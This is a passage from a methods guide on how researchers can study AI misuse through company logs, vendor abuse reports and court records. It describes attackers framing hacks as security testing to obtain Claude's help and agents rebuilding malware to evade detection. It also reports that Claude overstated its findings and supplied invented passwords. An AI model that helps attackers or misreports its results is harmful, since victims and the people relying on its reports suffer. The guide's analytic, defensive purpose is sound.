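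Technical skill is a harder case because Claude graded it, based on each account's prompts and use of tools. To test the effect of these grades, the researchers removed skill from the score. The six most dangerous accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.96 across all 832 accounts. Claude's grades therefore had little effect on the ranking, but the two sets of scores were bound to be similar because they shared most of their components. The test also doesn't show whether the grades were right.

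That matters for another of the study's conclusions, that skill hardly predicts risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, but grading errors weaken correlations. If half of the variation in Claude's skill grades were random error and the rest of the score were perfectly measured, the true correlation would be about 0.40. Skill is also particularly difficult to grade, because Claude has to judge how good a programmer someone is from conversations in which Claude did much of the programming.

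The score also gives extra points for using Claude Code or connecting to Claude through other software, since these can automate an attack. Yet Guru and colleagues found that risk scores were similar across interfaces. Either the extra points made little difference, or people who used the ordinary chat window scored higher on the other criteria. The researchers don't report scores without the interface points, which would have been a useful check. The comparison group was also small, since about 80% of accounts had misused Claude Code.

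The number of techniques per account is probably due in part to the selection rule, because Guru and colleagues excluded accounts with too little activity to classify, and many of those would have had fewer techniques. This qualifies their remark that five years ago, 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced operation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter write-up of the study, adds that the least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, and takes this as a sign that AI has weakened the link between skill and the number of techniques used. Without equivalent figures from before AI, or for hackers who don't use it, nobody can tell whether the link used to be stronger.

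The rise from 33% to 56% may overstate how much the scores changed. When many accounts score close to the line between two risk levels, a small general increase moves many of them across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about six points to every account would produce the whole rise. A move towards Claude Code could have added some of those points, and the researchers accept that better detection may also have contributed.

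They do have some evidence of a change in behaviour that doesn't depend on the risk score. Between the two halves of the year, account discovery became 8.9% more common, automated data theft rose by 6.2%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. The changes are small, and Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle", a word missing from the shorter account. Their claim that the number of hackers using AI is growing has less support, because a sample selected for its detail can't show how many there are.

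The study's technique counts are still the best public description of what hackers asked a leading chatbot to do, and they don't depend on the risk scores. The scores are more useful for deciding which accounts Anthropic's investigators should examine first than for measuring how the threat has changed.

### Chat logs that anyone can study

Some chat logs are available because users agreed to share them. WildChat contains around a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record and publish what they typed. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection, came from a website where visitors could try different models.

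Outsiders can use these datasets to test a misuse classifier or study how people word their jailbreaks, and other teams can repeat the work. But the datasets are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with Claude's own traffic and found that WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, while LMSYS had more people testing what the models could do and what they would refuse. A fraudster who reads the terms has good reason to go elsewhere, whereas someone who is only curious whether a chatbot will explain bomb-making may be happy to use a free demonstration.

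Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. With donated histories, researchers know how many people they are studying and can see how each person's use developed over time. But offenders who want to hide their misuse wouldn't volunteer, and a sample of that size might include few or none of those who would. If none of the 1,057 had used ChatGPT for fraud, the rate among people willing to donate could still be almost 0.3%.

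Donated logs are hard to anonymise. Of the 1.24 million messages that Zaman and Garimella collected, 34.5% contained personal information. They deleted messages in which people had explicitly described themselves, then used a language model to guess each user's age group, gender and country from the rest. The guesses exposed people who fitted the model's assumptions and misidentified those who didn't. Both outcomes are worse in a study of crime, because a correct guess could help expose an offender and a wrong one could cast suspicion on somebody else.

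### A legal right to data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission applied these rules to ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot they cover (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

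Article 40 of the Act creates two kinds of access. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that researchers without special approval, including those at non-profits, can get the service's publicly accessible data. This is more useful for studying a social network, where offenders post in public, than ChatGPT, where conversations are mostly private. Approved researchers can request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU or test whether a company's response to them is adequate. These risks include the spread of illegal content and threats to public security, so a study of AI-written fraud or propaganda could plausibly qualify.

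It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers, because the Commission designated it as a search engine. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but people can also chat without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. If regulators reject that argument, researchers may get data on searches but not on the conversations in which most misuse happens.

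Under rules the European Commission adopted in July 2025, a national regulator must approve each researcher, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. Applicants must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide the data.

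Companies haven't always cooperated with these rules. By October 2025 the Commission had issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data at four platforms (EU Reporter, 2025). But the campaign group AlgorithmWatch has had access approved and is using it to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

A good first request for data on misuse would be for counts rather than conversations. Researchers could ask OpenAI how many accounts it banned for fraud each month, how many of those accounts had used the search function, and when it changed the classifiers that found them. A regulator would approve this more easily than a request for thousands of private chats.

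### Safe harbours

Researchers who can't get a company's logs can still test its model by asking for what a criminal would want. This usually breaks the terms of service, so the company may close their accounts or sue them. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules.

Companies often offer researchers protection through policies that invite people to report security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no way to report a flaw and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI risks. Reports about stealing a model were within scope in 90% of cases, compared with 27% for reports about jailbreaks. A researcher who shows that a chatbot will write a romance scam may therefore get no protection, even from a company that rewards people for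 finding ordinary software bugs.

To be useful for misuse research, a safe harbour would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits. Researchers would still need the logs to find out what real offenders do, such as how many people have asked a model to help with a scam, because tests can only show whether the model will help.

### Whether embedded evaluators can see misuse data

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. They get much closer access than other researchers do, but their main job is to study misbehaviour by AI models rather than misuse by customers.

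OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and how well its models are aligned. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither the Apollo Research project nor the Transluce one is about fraudsters or hackers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

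Outside researchers' access to Anthropic's logs is less clear. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic allows independent researchers to look under the hood*, reports that METR's staff have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can make METR remove some information, including customer data. That suggests METR may come across some customer data, but its access doesn't amount to permission to search the logs for criminals, which Anthropic has restricted even among its own staff.

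Broad access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose the removals. A misuse study under the same conditions might confirm that the 832 accounts were typical of the hackers Anthropic bans, without showing readers the evidence for that conclusion.

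These arrangements may widen. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership that includes testing the company's safeguards. It notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see, so misuse researchers have a good opportunity to ask that those standards include access to usage logs.

### Why companies refuse, and possible answers

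Privacy is the strongest reason for companies to refuse access. People tell chatbots about their health, families and work, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. But many questions about misuse can be answered with totals alone. Researchers could send their analysis to the company, which would run it on its own machines and add a little random noise to the results before returning them. For a simple count with the privacy parameter ε set to 1, the noise would typically be one or two accounts. That would make almost no difference to the count of 560 accounts that used Claude to write malware, but it would make a count of two meaningless. Somebody independent would still have to check that the company had run the analysis properly on the right data.

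Companies also have security reasons for withholding data. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and a hacker would benefit from knowing which prompts set off an alarm. Vetted researchers could see such details and leave them out of their papers, or publish them once the company has changed its defences. Security is a weaker argument against publishing old totals, because a hacker gains little from knowing how many accounts a company banned months ago.

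The commercial reasons are harder to overcome. Tamkin and colleagues admit that releasing usage data can reveal information about a company's customers to competitors, even when the release would be in the public interest. A company that reports a lot of misuse may also look worse than a competitor that never looked for it. Voluntary disclosure puts the most open company at a disadvantage, so rules that apply to every large provider would reduce both problems.

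*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments set up an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others combine what they know about attacks. Google already does something similar internally by comparing logs from its Gemini models with malware recovered from real incidents. An exchange could piece together an attack that someone had split between several companies' models. But it would hold a lot of sensitive information in one place, so it would need strict limits on what companies send and how long it keeps the data.

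Companies could publish some of the missing numbers without an exchange or a new law. Anthropic could say how many accounts it banned for hacking in each month of its study and how many it left out for lack of detail. It could also publish the average for each part of the risk score in both halves of the year. None of these figures would expose a customer's conversations. They would show whether the rise from 33% to 56% came from what the hackers did, the tools they used or the way Anthropic scored them.

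## Using the abuse reports that AI companies publish

Few outsiders can read usage logs, so most of what the public knows about these logs comes from the abuse reports that AI companies publish. The reports contain details available nowhere else, such as what a spy asked a chatbot to fix. But each company chooses the cases, writes about its own product and often mixes what it saw with what it concluded. Researchers have to separate the observations from the conclusions before they can compare cases.

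### A coding sheet

A simple coding sheet has one row for each operation and nine columns:

1. **Actor:** who did it, leaving out anyone who took part unknowingly.
2. **Dates:** when the activity, the ban and the publication happened, recorded separately.
3. **Model:** which AI system the actor used.
4. **Seen directly:** what was in the prompts, outputs, tool calls or account details.
5. **Inferred:** what the company concluded from these.
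6. **Basis for attribution:** why the company blames this actor.
7. **Outside corroboration:** who else confirms the account, and whether they had evidence of their own.
8. **Outcome:** what happened, and who says so.
9. **Claimed uplift:** what the company says AI added, and compared with what.

The coder copies the sentence behind each entry because its verb can show whether the company vouches for an outcome or only repeats someone's claim. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic states that one group of extortionists took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. It also reports that they "claimed" they could remotely control car chargers in people's homes. Anthropic vouches for the theft, but the claim about the chargers may be a boast. The coder should record a missing detail as "not stated" rather than "no".

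Some of what looks like evidence in these reports is illustration. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes ransom notes and instruction files labelled "simulated", with details replaced by descriptions in brackets. Researchers studying how criminals word their threats shouldn't treat these as samples of criminals' writing.

The table below applies the sheet to two cases. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for a Russian spying operation. Microsoft (2026) and the security company ReliaQuest described some of the same activity. Dark Clark is a Russian propaganda operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

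| | GTG-20006 | Dark Clark |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Russian-speaking operators, one known as "JackPoterz" | Operators in Russia, but not the local researchers they hired |
| Dates | AI use since February 2026, according to Microsoft; Anthropic's report came out in September | Fakes circulated in March and May 2026; OpenAI's report came out on 8 October |
| Model | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | ChatGPT |
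| Seen directly | Building malware, running phishing, sorting stolen data | Writing reports to a superior, translating, scripting fake recordings |
| Inferred | Links to the Russian state | Control of a think tank, possible links to a known propaganda network |
| Basis for attribution | Language, targets, methods and public reporting | Language, apparent location, discussions of staff and pay |
| Outside corroboration | Microsoft and ReliaQuest, for the hotel attacks | Press articles, fact-checks and official denials |
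| Outcome | Email stolen from at least eight organisations, among other thefts | Stories in Peruvian and Polish media |
| Claimed uplift | Automatic rebuilding of malware that defenders had detected | Some tasks became easier |

### GTG-20006: two views of one operation

The operators of GTG-20006 used Claude to automate most of their work, from registering web addresses to organising stolen email. One set of AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's malware. If so, other agents rebuilt it until it went undetected, then put it on a server ready for new victims. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

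The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine or military drones. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to fake software updates containing malware.

Microsoft saw the hotel attacks from the victims' side, and its account closely matches Anthropic's. Both describe altered network settings, fake updates, malware that stops security software from updating, and a trick that gets people to approve a hacker's login on a genuine Microsoft page. Microsoft also reports a separate program disguised as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic lists one called CloudSyncSvc. This overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

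The two accounts aren't independent, though. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic refers readers to Microsoft's report. Anthropic is also cautious about attribution, describing its findings as "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the US and UK governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A coder who records both companies' attributions to Midnight Blizzard may be counting the same judgement twice.

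ReliaQuest's evidence is more useful because the company investigated compromised networks itself. According to The Hacker News (2026), it found that the gateway that lets guests onto the Wi-Fi also gave their devices the addresses of websites. Anyone who controlled the gateway could therefore send guests to a fake site. CPO Magazine links the campaign ReliaQuest described to APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, but Microsoft attributes the same activity to Midnight Blizzard. A coder can be confident about how the attack worked, but much less so about which Russian agency was behind it.

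Microsoft's report covers the hotel campaign and thefts from Microsoft 365 accounts, but not the theft of more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic remains the only source for that theft.

As for uplift, Microsoft says AI supported "a significant portion" of the group's operations, but its evidence is modest. Tidy code and detailed comments suggest that AI might have helped to write one of the programs. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", attackers can now replace detected malware faster than defenders can respond, but it doesn't report how long a rebuild took with or without Claude. Microsoft dates the group's use of the login trick to August 2024 and its AI use to February 2026, so someone with Microsoft's records could compare the group's pace before and after it started using AI.

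### Dark Clark: reports to the boss

The Dark Clark operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports gave OpenAI a rare view of how such an operation manages its staff, but they are poor evidence of what the operation achieved.

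For example, the operators discussed pay, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank led by an invented woman named Mia Clark. OpenAI concluded from this that the operators probably controlled the center (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). The center's researchers in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, so they don't count as misuse actors.

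The operators had more reason to lie about their successes. People whose pay or next budget depends on results tend to exaggerate them, and their superiors can't easily check what happened at a school in Peru. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

In the Peruvian case, outside evidence could confirm only part of the operators' account. They claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they told their superiors some schools had complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that stories about the events appeared in Peruvian and Polish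 media, and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded. This shows that the story spread, but not how many schools took part, because the operators said they had placed the stories themselves.

OpenAI also cited reactions from people independent of the operators. In March, fact-checkers at Lupa Media debunked a video claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit soldiers for Ukraine. In May, the Bolivian government denied a fake recording about plans to cut off water to La Paz. An official denial shows that a rumour spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it.

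OpenAI was more cautious about who employed the operators. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a Russian influence network, far more than about any other Russian organisation, and claimed credit for some activities that others had linked to it. They might have worked for Politology or competed with it. Lautman notes that investigators had separately found Politology's invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. They are good evidence that the network paid for AI, but nobody has shown that the accounts belonged to Dark Clark.

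### What an impact scale measures

OpenAI grades influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020, before he joined the company. The lowest categories are for material that stays among the accounts that posted it. Category 4 generally means that the material reached mainstream media, category 5 that prominent people amplified it, and category 6 that it led to a change in policy or a risk of violence.

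OpenAI rated Dark Clark category 5, the first time it had given an operation that rating. Most operations are rated category 1 or 2. One category 2 operation intended to flood Facebook pages with comments, but none of the comments OpenAI identified got more than nine likes, replies or shares. OpenAI learned the goal from the operators' prompts and could check the result on Facebook, which is a good way to combine the two kinds of evidence.

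The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. OpenAI gave a 4 to an earlier Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin American media, even though it couldn't tell how many people had engaged with them and suspected that some placements were paid for. An Iranian operation in the October 2026 report also got a 4 for publishing almost 100 articles under false names. One outlet was the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Staff don't review posts there before publication, so getting an article published is much easier than fooling an editor.

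The grades also don't measure what AI contributed. Dark Clark used ChatGPT for a lot of its paperwork, but it got a 5 with the help of hired researchers, fake emails and planted stories. A researcher who treated the 5 as a measure of uplift would credit ChatGPT with all that other work. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled those from before AI.

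Based on the 30 influence operations it has exposed, OpenAI says that operations placing material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, but if OpenAI measures reach on the Breakout Scale, the result follows partly from how the scale is defined, because an operation is rated 4 for getting into the mainstream media.

### What unusual cases can't show

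Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report for being notable and novel, not typical, so researchers can't use them to tell how common misuse is, which kinds are most frequent or what an average offender does. The romance fraudster Tomas, who mostly asks for help with his Spanish, wouldn't be included even if there were 100,000 people like him.

These cases can't establish a trend, either. In most of the hacking operations in the report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. But Anthropic selected these operations, and a company that looks for novelty will keep finding more advanced cases even if ordinary offenders don't change. The same problem affects Anthropic's claim that a method of automated attack has spread to "every class of actors we investigated". The cases show that several kinds of group have used the method, but not what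 share of each kind has used it.

Even so, one well-documented operation that automatically rebuilds its malware is enough to tell defenders that they should prepare for it.

### GTG-1002 and the demand for evidence

The method came to public attention in November 2025, when Anthropic described GTG-1002, a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators presented their attacks to Claude as legitimate security testing. They used it to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, but also reported that Claude's output overstated its findings and sometimes included passwords that didn't work.

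Some security specialists weren't convinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for on their own systems. A blogger known as djnn also asked for these, and for the evidence that the group was Chinese. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that hackers could get such good results from a model that frustrated everyone else.

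Anthropic first reported that the attack involved thousands of requests per second, but quickly corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The correction made the attack look considerably less superhuman, and an outsider couldn't have found the error without the logs.

Anthropic released more detail in June 2026, when Guru and colleagues reported that GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to freely available hacking tools. They also listed some of its techniques, which fell under 13 of the 14 tactics in MITRE's catalogue. These details make the account easier to understand and compare with other attacks. But a technique number describes a kind of action, such as remote login, so a possible victim can't search for it as they would for a known hacker's network address.

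The critics' request was reasonable, but the lack of public indicators doesn't mean the attack was invented. Ordinary hacking tools leave the same traces whoever uses them, and the evidence of what was unusual about this operation was in Anthropic's logs. The company may also have shared indicators privately, as it said it had done in an earlier extortion case. Its September 2026 report includes public indicators for several groups, which is closer to what the critics wanted. For GTG-1002, though, the public still relies almost entirely on Anthropic's word.

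### What different companies disclose

The large AI companies publish different things, partly because they see different parts of an operation:

| Company | Typical report | Most useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Case studies, many about propaganda | What operators asked for, compared with what appeared online | Little sign of how much AI contributed to the result |
| Anthropic | Long case studies, many about hacking | How an operation used AI at each stage | Outcomes that outsiders often can't check |
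| Google | Reviews of how state-backed groups and criminals use Gemini, with malware analysis | Links between AI use and recovered malware | Shares and examples without the totals behind them |
| Microsoft | Technical reports on a hacking campaign | Malware, servers and effects on victims | Limited detail about how the hackers used AI |

In January 2025, for example, Google reported that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of the use of Gemini by the influence operators it had identified. It didn't publish the number of groups, accounts or prompts, so readers can't tell whether this use was widespread or came from a few very active people. They also can't compare that share with the number of Iranian cases in an OpenAI report, because a share of use and a count of cases are different units.

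Each company also directly sees only what happens on its own services. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a Russian propaganda operation had tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. The sheet's "seen directly" column would therefore be incomplete for almost any group that uses more than one model, and a coder shouldn't assume that the group relied mainly on the reporting company's model.

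### Counting one case twice

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts covers March 2025 to March 2026. Verizon's annual data breach report, published two weeks earlier, includes a study of 793 "threat actors" (described in Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap*, 2026). Both studies used MITRE's catalogue, and the typical number of techniques was 16 in one and 15 in the other. They look like two studies with similar results.

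Verizon's figures came from Anthropic, which says it published some of the results from its account study in Verizon's report. They cover a period that ended a month earlier. Adding the two counts would give 1,625 cases, but the number of different accounts may be little more than 832. Researchers also learn almost nothing new from the agreement between 15 and 16, because any bias in how Anthropic found or classified accounts would affect both.

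GTG-1002 is another operation that is easy to count more than once. It has its own report, appears in the 832-account study and MITRE's catalogue, and is mentioned in news stories and policy reviews. Someone who collected these documents without linking them could count it five times.

Republished reports also make cases hard to count. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) has its own page, dated 1 June, and OpenAI announced the full report in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), dated 10 June. The full report covers two groups of accounts, but the AI Incident Database's *Communities debating AI data center development* lists them as one incident. A researcher could count one, two or three cases, depending on the source.

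The solution is to keep separate lists of operations, bans and publications, linked by an identifier. "Stop News" would be listed as one operation, although OpenAI wrote about it in October 2024 and again a year later, after it returned. The later ban would be listed separately to record that return.

Some links between cases will remain uncertain. OpenAI found that an account in one Chinese operation had posted images previously shared by accounts in another, but didn't consider this enough to prove a connection. The researcher can mark the two as possibly linked and calculate the total twice, counting them once as one case and once as two.

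Malware names need the same care. Anthropic lists five Windows programs for GTG-20006, and Microsoft names three tools for the hotel campaign. At least two of these eight names probably refer to the same program, which would make the total less than eight.

### Commercial motives

Forrester, a market research company that advises security teams, explains in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* why AI companies publish these reports: "It is marketing". A report shows potential customers that the company found and stopped criminals, and a frightening story can also advertise how capable a model is. The reports can't describe criminals nobody noticed.

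Commercial interests can affect which cases a company reports and how it explains them. For example, Anthropic found no hacking with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and points to their safeguards. That may be the reason, but these models were also newer, and Mythos was available to fewer people. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if their opponents look like foreign agents, so it had an obvious interest in exposing the Chinese campaign against American data centres. But it gave the campaign only a 1 for impact, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. That makes its account more believable, because a higher grade would have served the company better. The article also cites a poll in which more Americans opposed a nearby data centre than a nearby nuclear power plant, so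 the campaign is hardly needed to explain the opposition.

Statements that make a company look worse, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude invented passwords, generally deserve more weight. So do details that others could prove wrong, including network addresses and published articles. Words like "unprecedented" and claims about the whole industry deserve less weight. Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 report that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns" across all leading models, but the company can't see its competitors' logs.

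Forrester still thinks security teams should read the reports, because only the companies that provide AI models can see how attackers use them. But researchers who rely on the reports alone would miss cases like the one Fortune (2026) describes, in which Russian-speaking criminals used Cursor, SpaceX's AI coding tool, to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other companies. Reuters made that case public, using data from the security company Gambit Security.

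## Using court records, crime complaints and incident databases

Court records are the best public source on what an offender did and how much money they took, because investigators can search phones, laptops and bank accounts that AI companies never see, and the accused can respond to the allegations. Court cases also usually begin with a victim or a tip to the police, whereas AI companies choose which cases go into their abuse reports. Court records are less reliable on the role of AI, because a court seldom has to decide whether a chatbot helped.

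### What each court document is worth

An allegation is one side's claim, an admission is something the defendant accepts, and a finding is something a judge or jury has decided. A claim about AI can begin as an allegation and end as a finding, but most cases finish before that happens. The table describes documents from US courts, whose files are easier to get than most.

| Document | Whose account it is | Status | Best use |
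|---|---|---|---|
| Affidavit | An investigator's, under oath | Allegation | How the police found the suspect, and what his devices held |
| Indictment | A prosecutor's, approved by a grand jury | Allegation | The exact charges and dates |
| Plea agreement | Both sides', after bargaining | Admission | Facts the defendant accepts |
| Trial exhibit | Whoever made the original record | Evidence | The wording of prompts and messages |
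| Judgment | The court's | Finding | Which charges succeeded, and the sentence |
| Sentencing remarks | The judge's | Findings mixed with opinion | Harm, motive and the defendant's role |
| Civil complaint | The person or company suing | Allegation | How the claimant thinks the scheme worked |

Affidavits often contain the most detail about AI, but nobody has tested their claims at that stage. The investigator only has to show probable cause for a search or an arrest, and has little reason to include evidence that points the other way. Indictments are shorter and follow the wording of the law. One in Minnesota accuses a school recess monitor of using AI to make abuse images from photographs he secretly took of pupils. The Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse* describes the case as pending. While a case is pending, a dataset should record only the prosecutors' allegations.

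Defendants who plead guilty admit the facts in the plea agreement, which may be fewer than those in the press release. They have a reason to accept the prosecutor's wording, since a deal often brings a shorter sentence. A trial exhibit, such as a printed chat, gives the exact words, but a lawyer for one side chose the extract.

A US judgment often lists only the charges and the sentence, and juries don't give reasons. Suppose a jury convicts Tomas, the hypothetical romance fraudster, after hearing that he wrote his messages with ChatGPT. The verdict establishes that he committed fraud, but not that the jurors believed he used ChatGPT.

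Judges say more when they pass sentence, though some of it is commentary. According to WCPO's *AI-generated images of children being sexually abused found in Boone County case*, Judge Benoit Gagnon wrote in a Canadian case about abuse images that "the use of deepfake technology in criminal hands is chilling". A coder should leave out such remarks and keep the passages about what the defendant did.

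Civil complaints need the most caution, because the plaintiff writes them to win. If the people sued never respond, a US court can treat the factual claims as admitted and enter a default judgment. Such a judgment looks like a finding even though nobody has argued the other side.

### Building a set of cases

Researchers who want more than a few striking prosecutions need a rule for finding them. A workable procedure has seven steps:

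1. Choose the courts and the dates. For example, a study could cover US federal cases in which prosecutors filed charges from 2023 onwards. State courts handle many image-abuse cases but are harder to search.
2. List the search terms. These should include product names ("ChatGPT", "Stable Diffusion"), everyday words ("deepfake", "nudify") and legal terms ("digital forgery"). PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges for documents and can't search their full text, so researchers also need to search opinions, press releases and news, and record where they found each case.
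3. Write the inclusion rule. A good one requires a court document in which somebody alleges, admits or finds that the defendant knowingly used generative AI to commit or prepare the offence. A news story alone is only a lead.
4. Give each defendant a number and attach every filing to it. The first complaint, a revised indictment, the plea and the appeal all belong to one person. A second number links people who worked together.
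5. Have two people code each case separately, copying the sentence that supports each code. They record what AI did, who says so, and whether the statement is an allegation, an admission or a finding.
6. Read some cases that the search didn't find. A random sample of 200 ordinary fraud files would give a rough idea of how many mentions of AI the search terms missed.
7. Recheck every open case on a fixed date. Courts dismiss charges, juries acquit people and appeal judges overturn convictions. The coders should keep the old entry with its date, so that readers can see what changed.

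### Four cases

In Ohio, James Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) describes the case as a first under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the Justice Department, he used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 models on his phone to make over 700 images for an abuse website.

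Strahler used AI to make the pictures, but the conviction alone doesn't prove that, because the Act's definition of a digital forgery also covers images made with other software. A coder should therefore check whether the AI tools appear in the facts Strahler accepted or only in the department's publicity. Neither source would show how many images he could have made without AI.

In 2024 the Justice Department brought two cases against people accused of making abuse images with generative AI, according to Reuters' *US prosecutors see rising threat of AI-generated child sex abuse imagery* (2024). In one, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make such images (GZERO Media's *US Justice Department vows to bring more cases against AI-generated CSAM*). They said his laptop held evidence of the prompts. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so if he ran it privately,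 no AI company would have had a log to search.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, citing a Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The other charges stood, and the government appealed. A judge deciding whether a charge is lawful assumes that the allegations are true, so it would be wrong to code this opinion as a finding that the man made the images.

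In October 2025 federal prosecutors accused a man of starting a fire in Los Angeles that later became the Palisades Fire. An agent's affidavit cited his ChatGPT history. Months before the fire, he had asked for a painting that included a burning forest and people running away. Soon after the fire started, he asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes cause one. Investigators thought he was trying to create an innocent explanation, but a smoker who feared he had started a fire by accident might ask the same question.

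On this account, the man's use of ChatGPT was evidence of his state of mind and did not help start a fire. He wouldn't count as a misuse actor even if the charge were true. A search for "ChatGPT" would still find the case, so the inclusion rule has to specify what the defendant used AI for.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court. It alleged they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, and had sold access along with software for evading the safeguards. In February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said people who bought access had made sexual images of celebrities.

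AI is central to this case because the defendants allegedly stole an AI service, which other people used to cause harm. Microsoft's complaint has more detail about the defendants' business than most criminal filings would. But Microsoft was the victim, the investigator and the owner of the logs, and it had an interest in showing that outsiders had broken in. Researchers coding the case should separate the people who built the software from those who sold access and those who made images. They can't tell from the complaint how many people made images, though this may have been the largest group.

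### Coding hundreds of opinions

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) searched an archive of US federal court opinions up to April 2026. They found 727 opinions with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. One researcher read them and removed 168 in which AI wasn't central to the dispute, leaving 559. The team developed its categories by hand over five rounds of ten cases, then had GPT-5 label the rest.

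Most of these disputes did not involve misuse. Intellectual property was the largest topic, and only 8.1% of the court opinions in the topic analysis (about 38) concerned "harmful conduct". Generative AI was the main technology in about 44 opinions. The number of opinions has more than doubled since 2023, but researchers can't tell from this whether more people are misusing AI.

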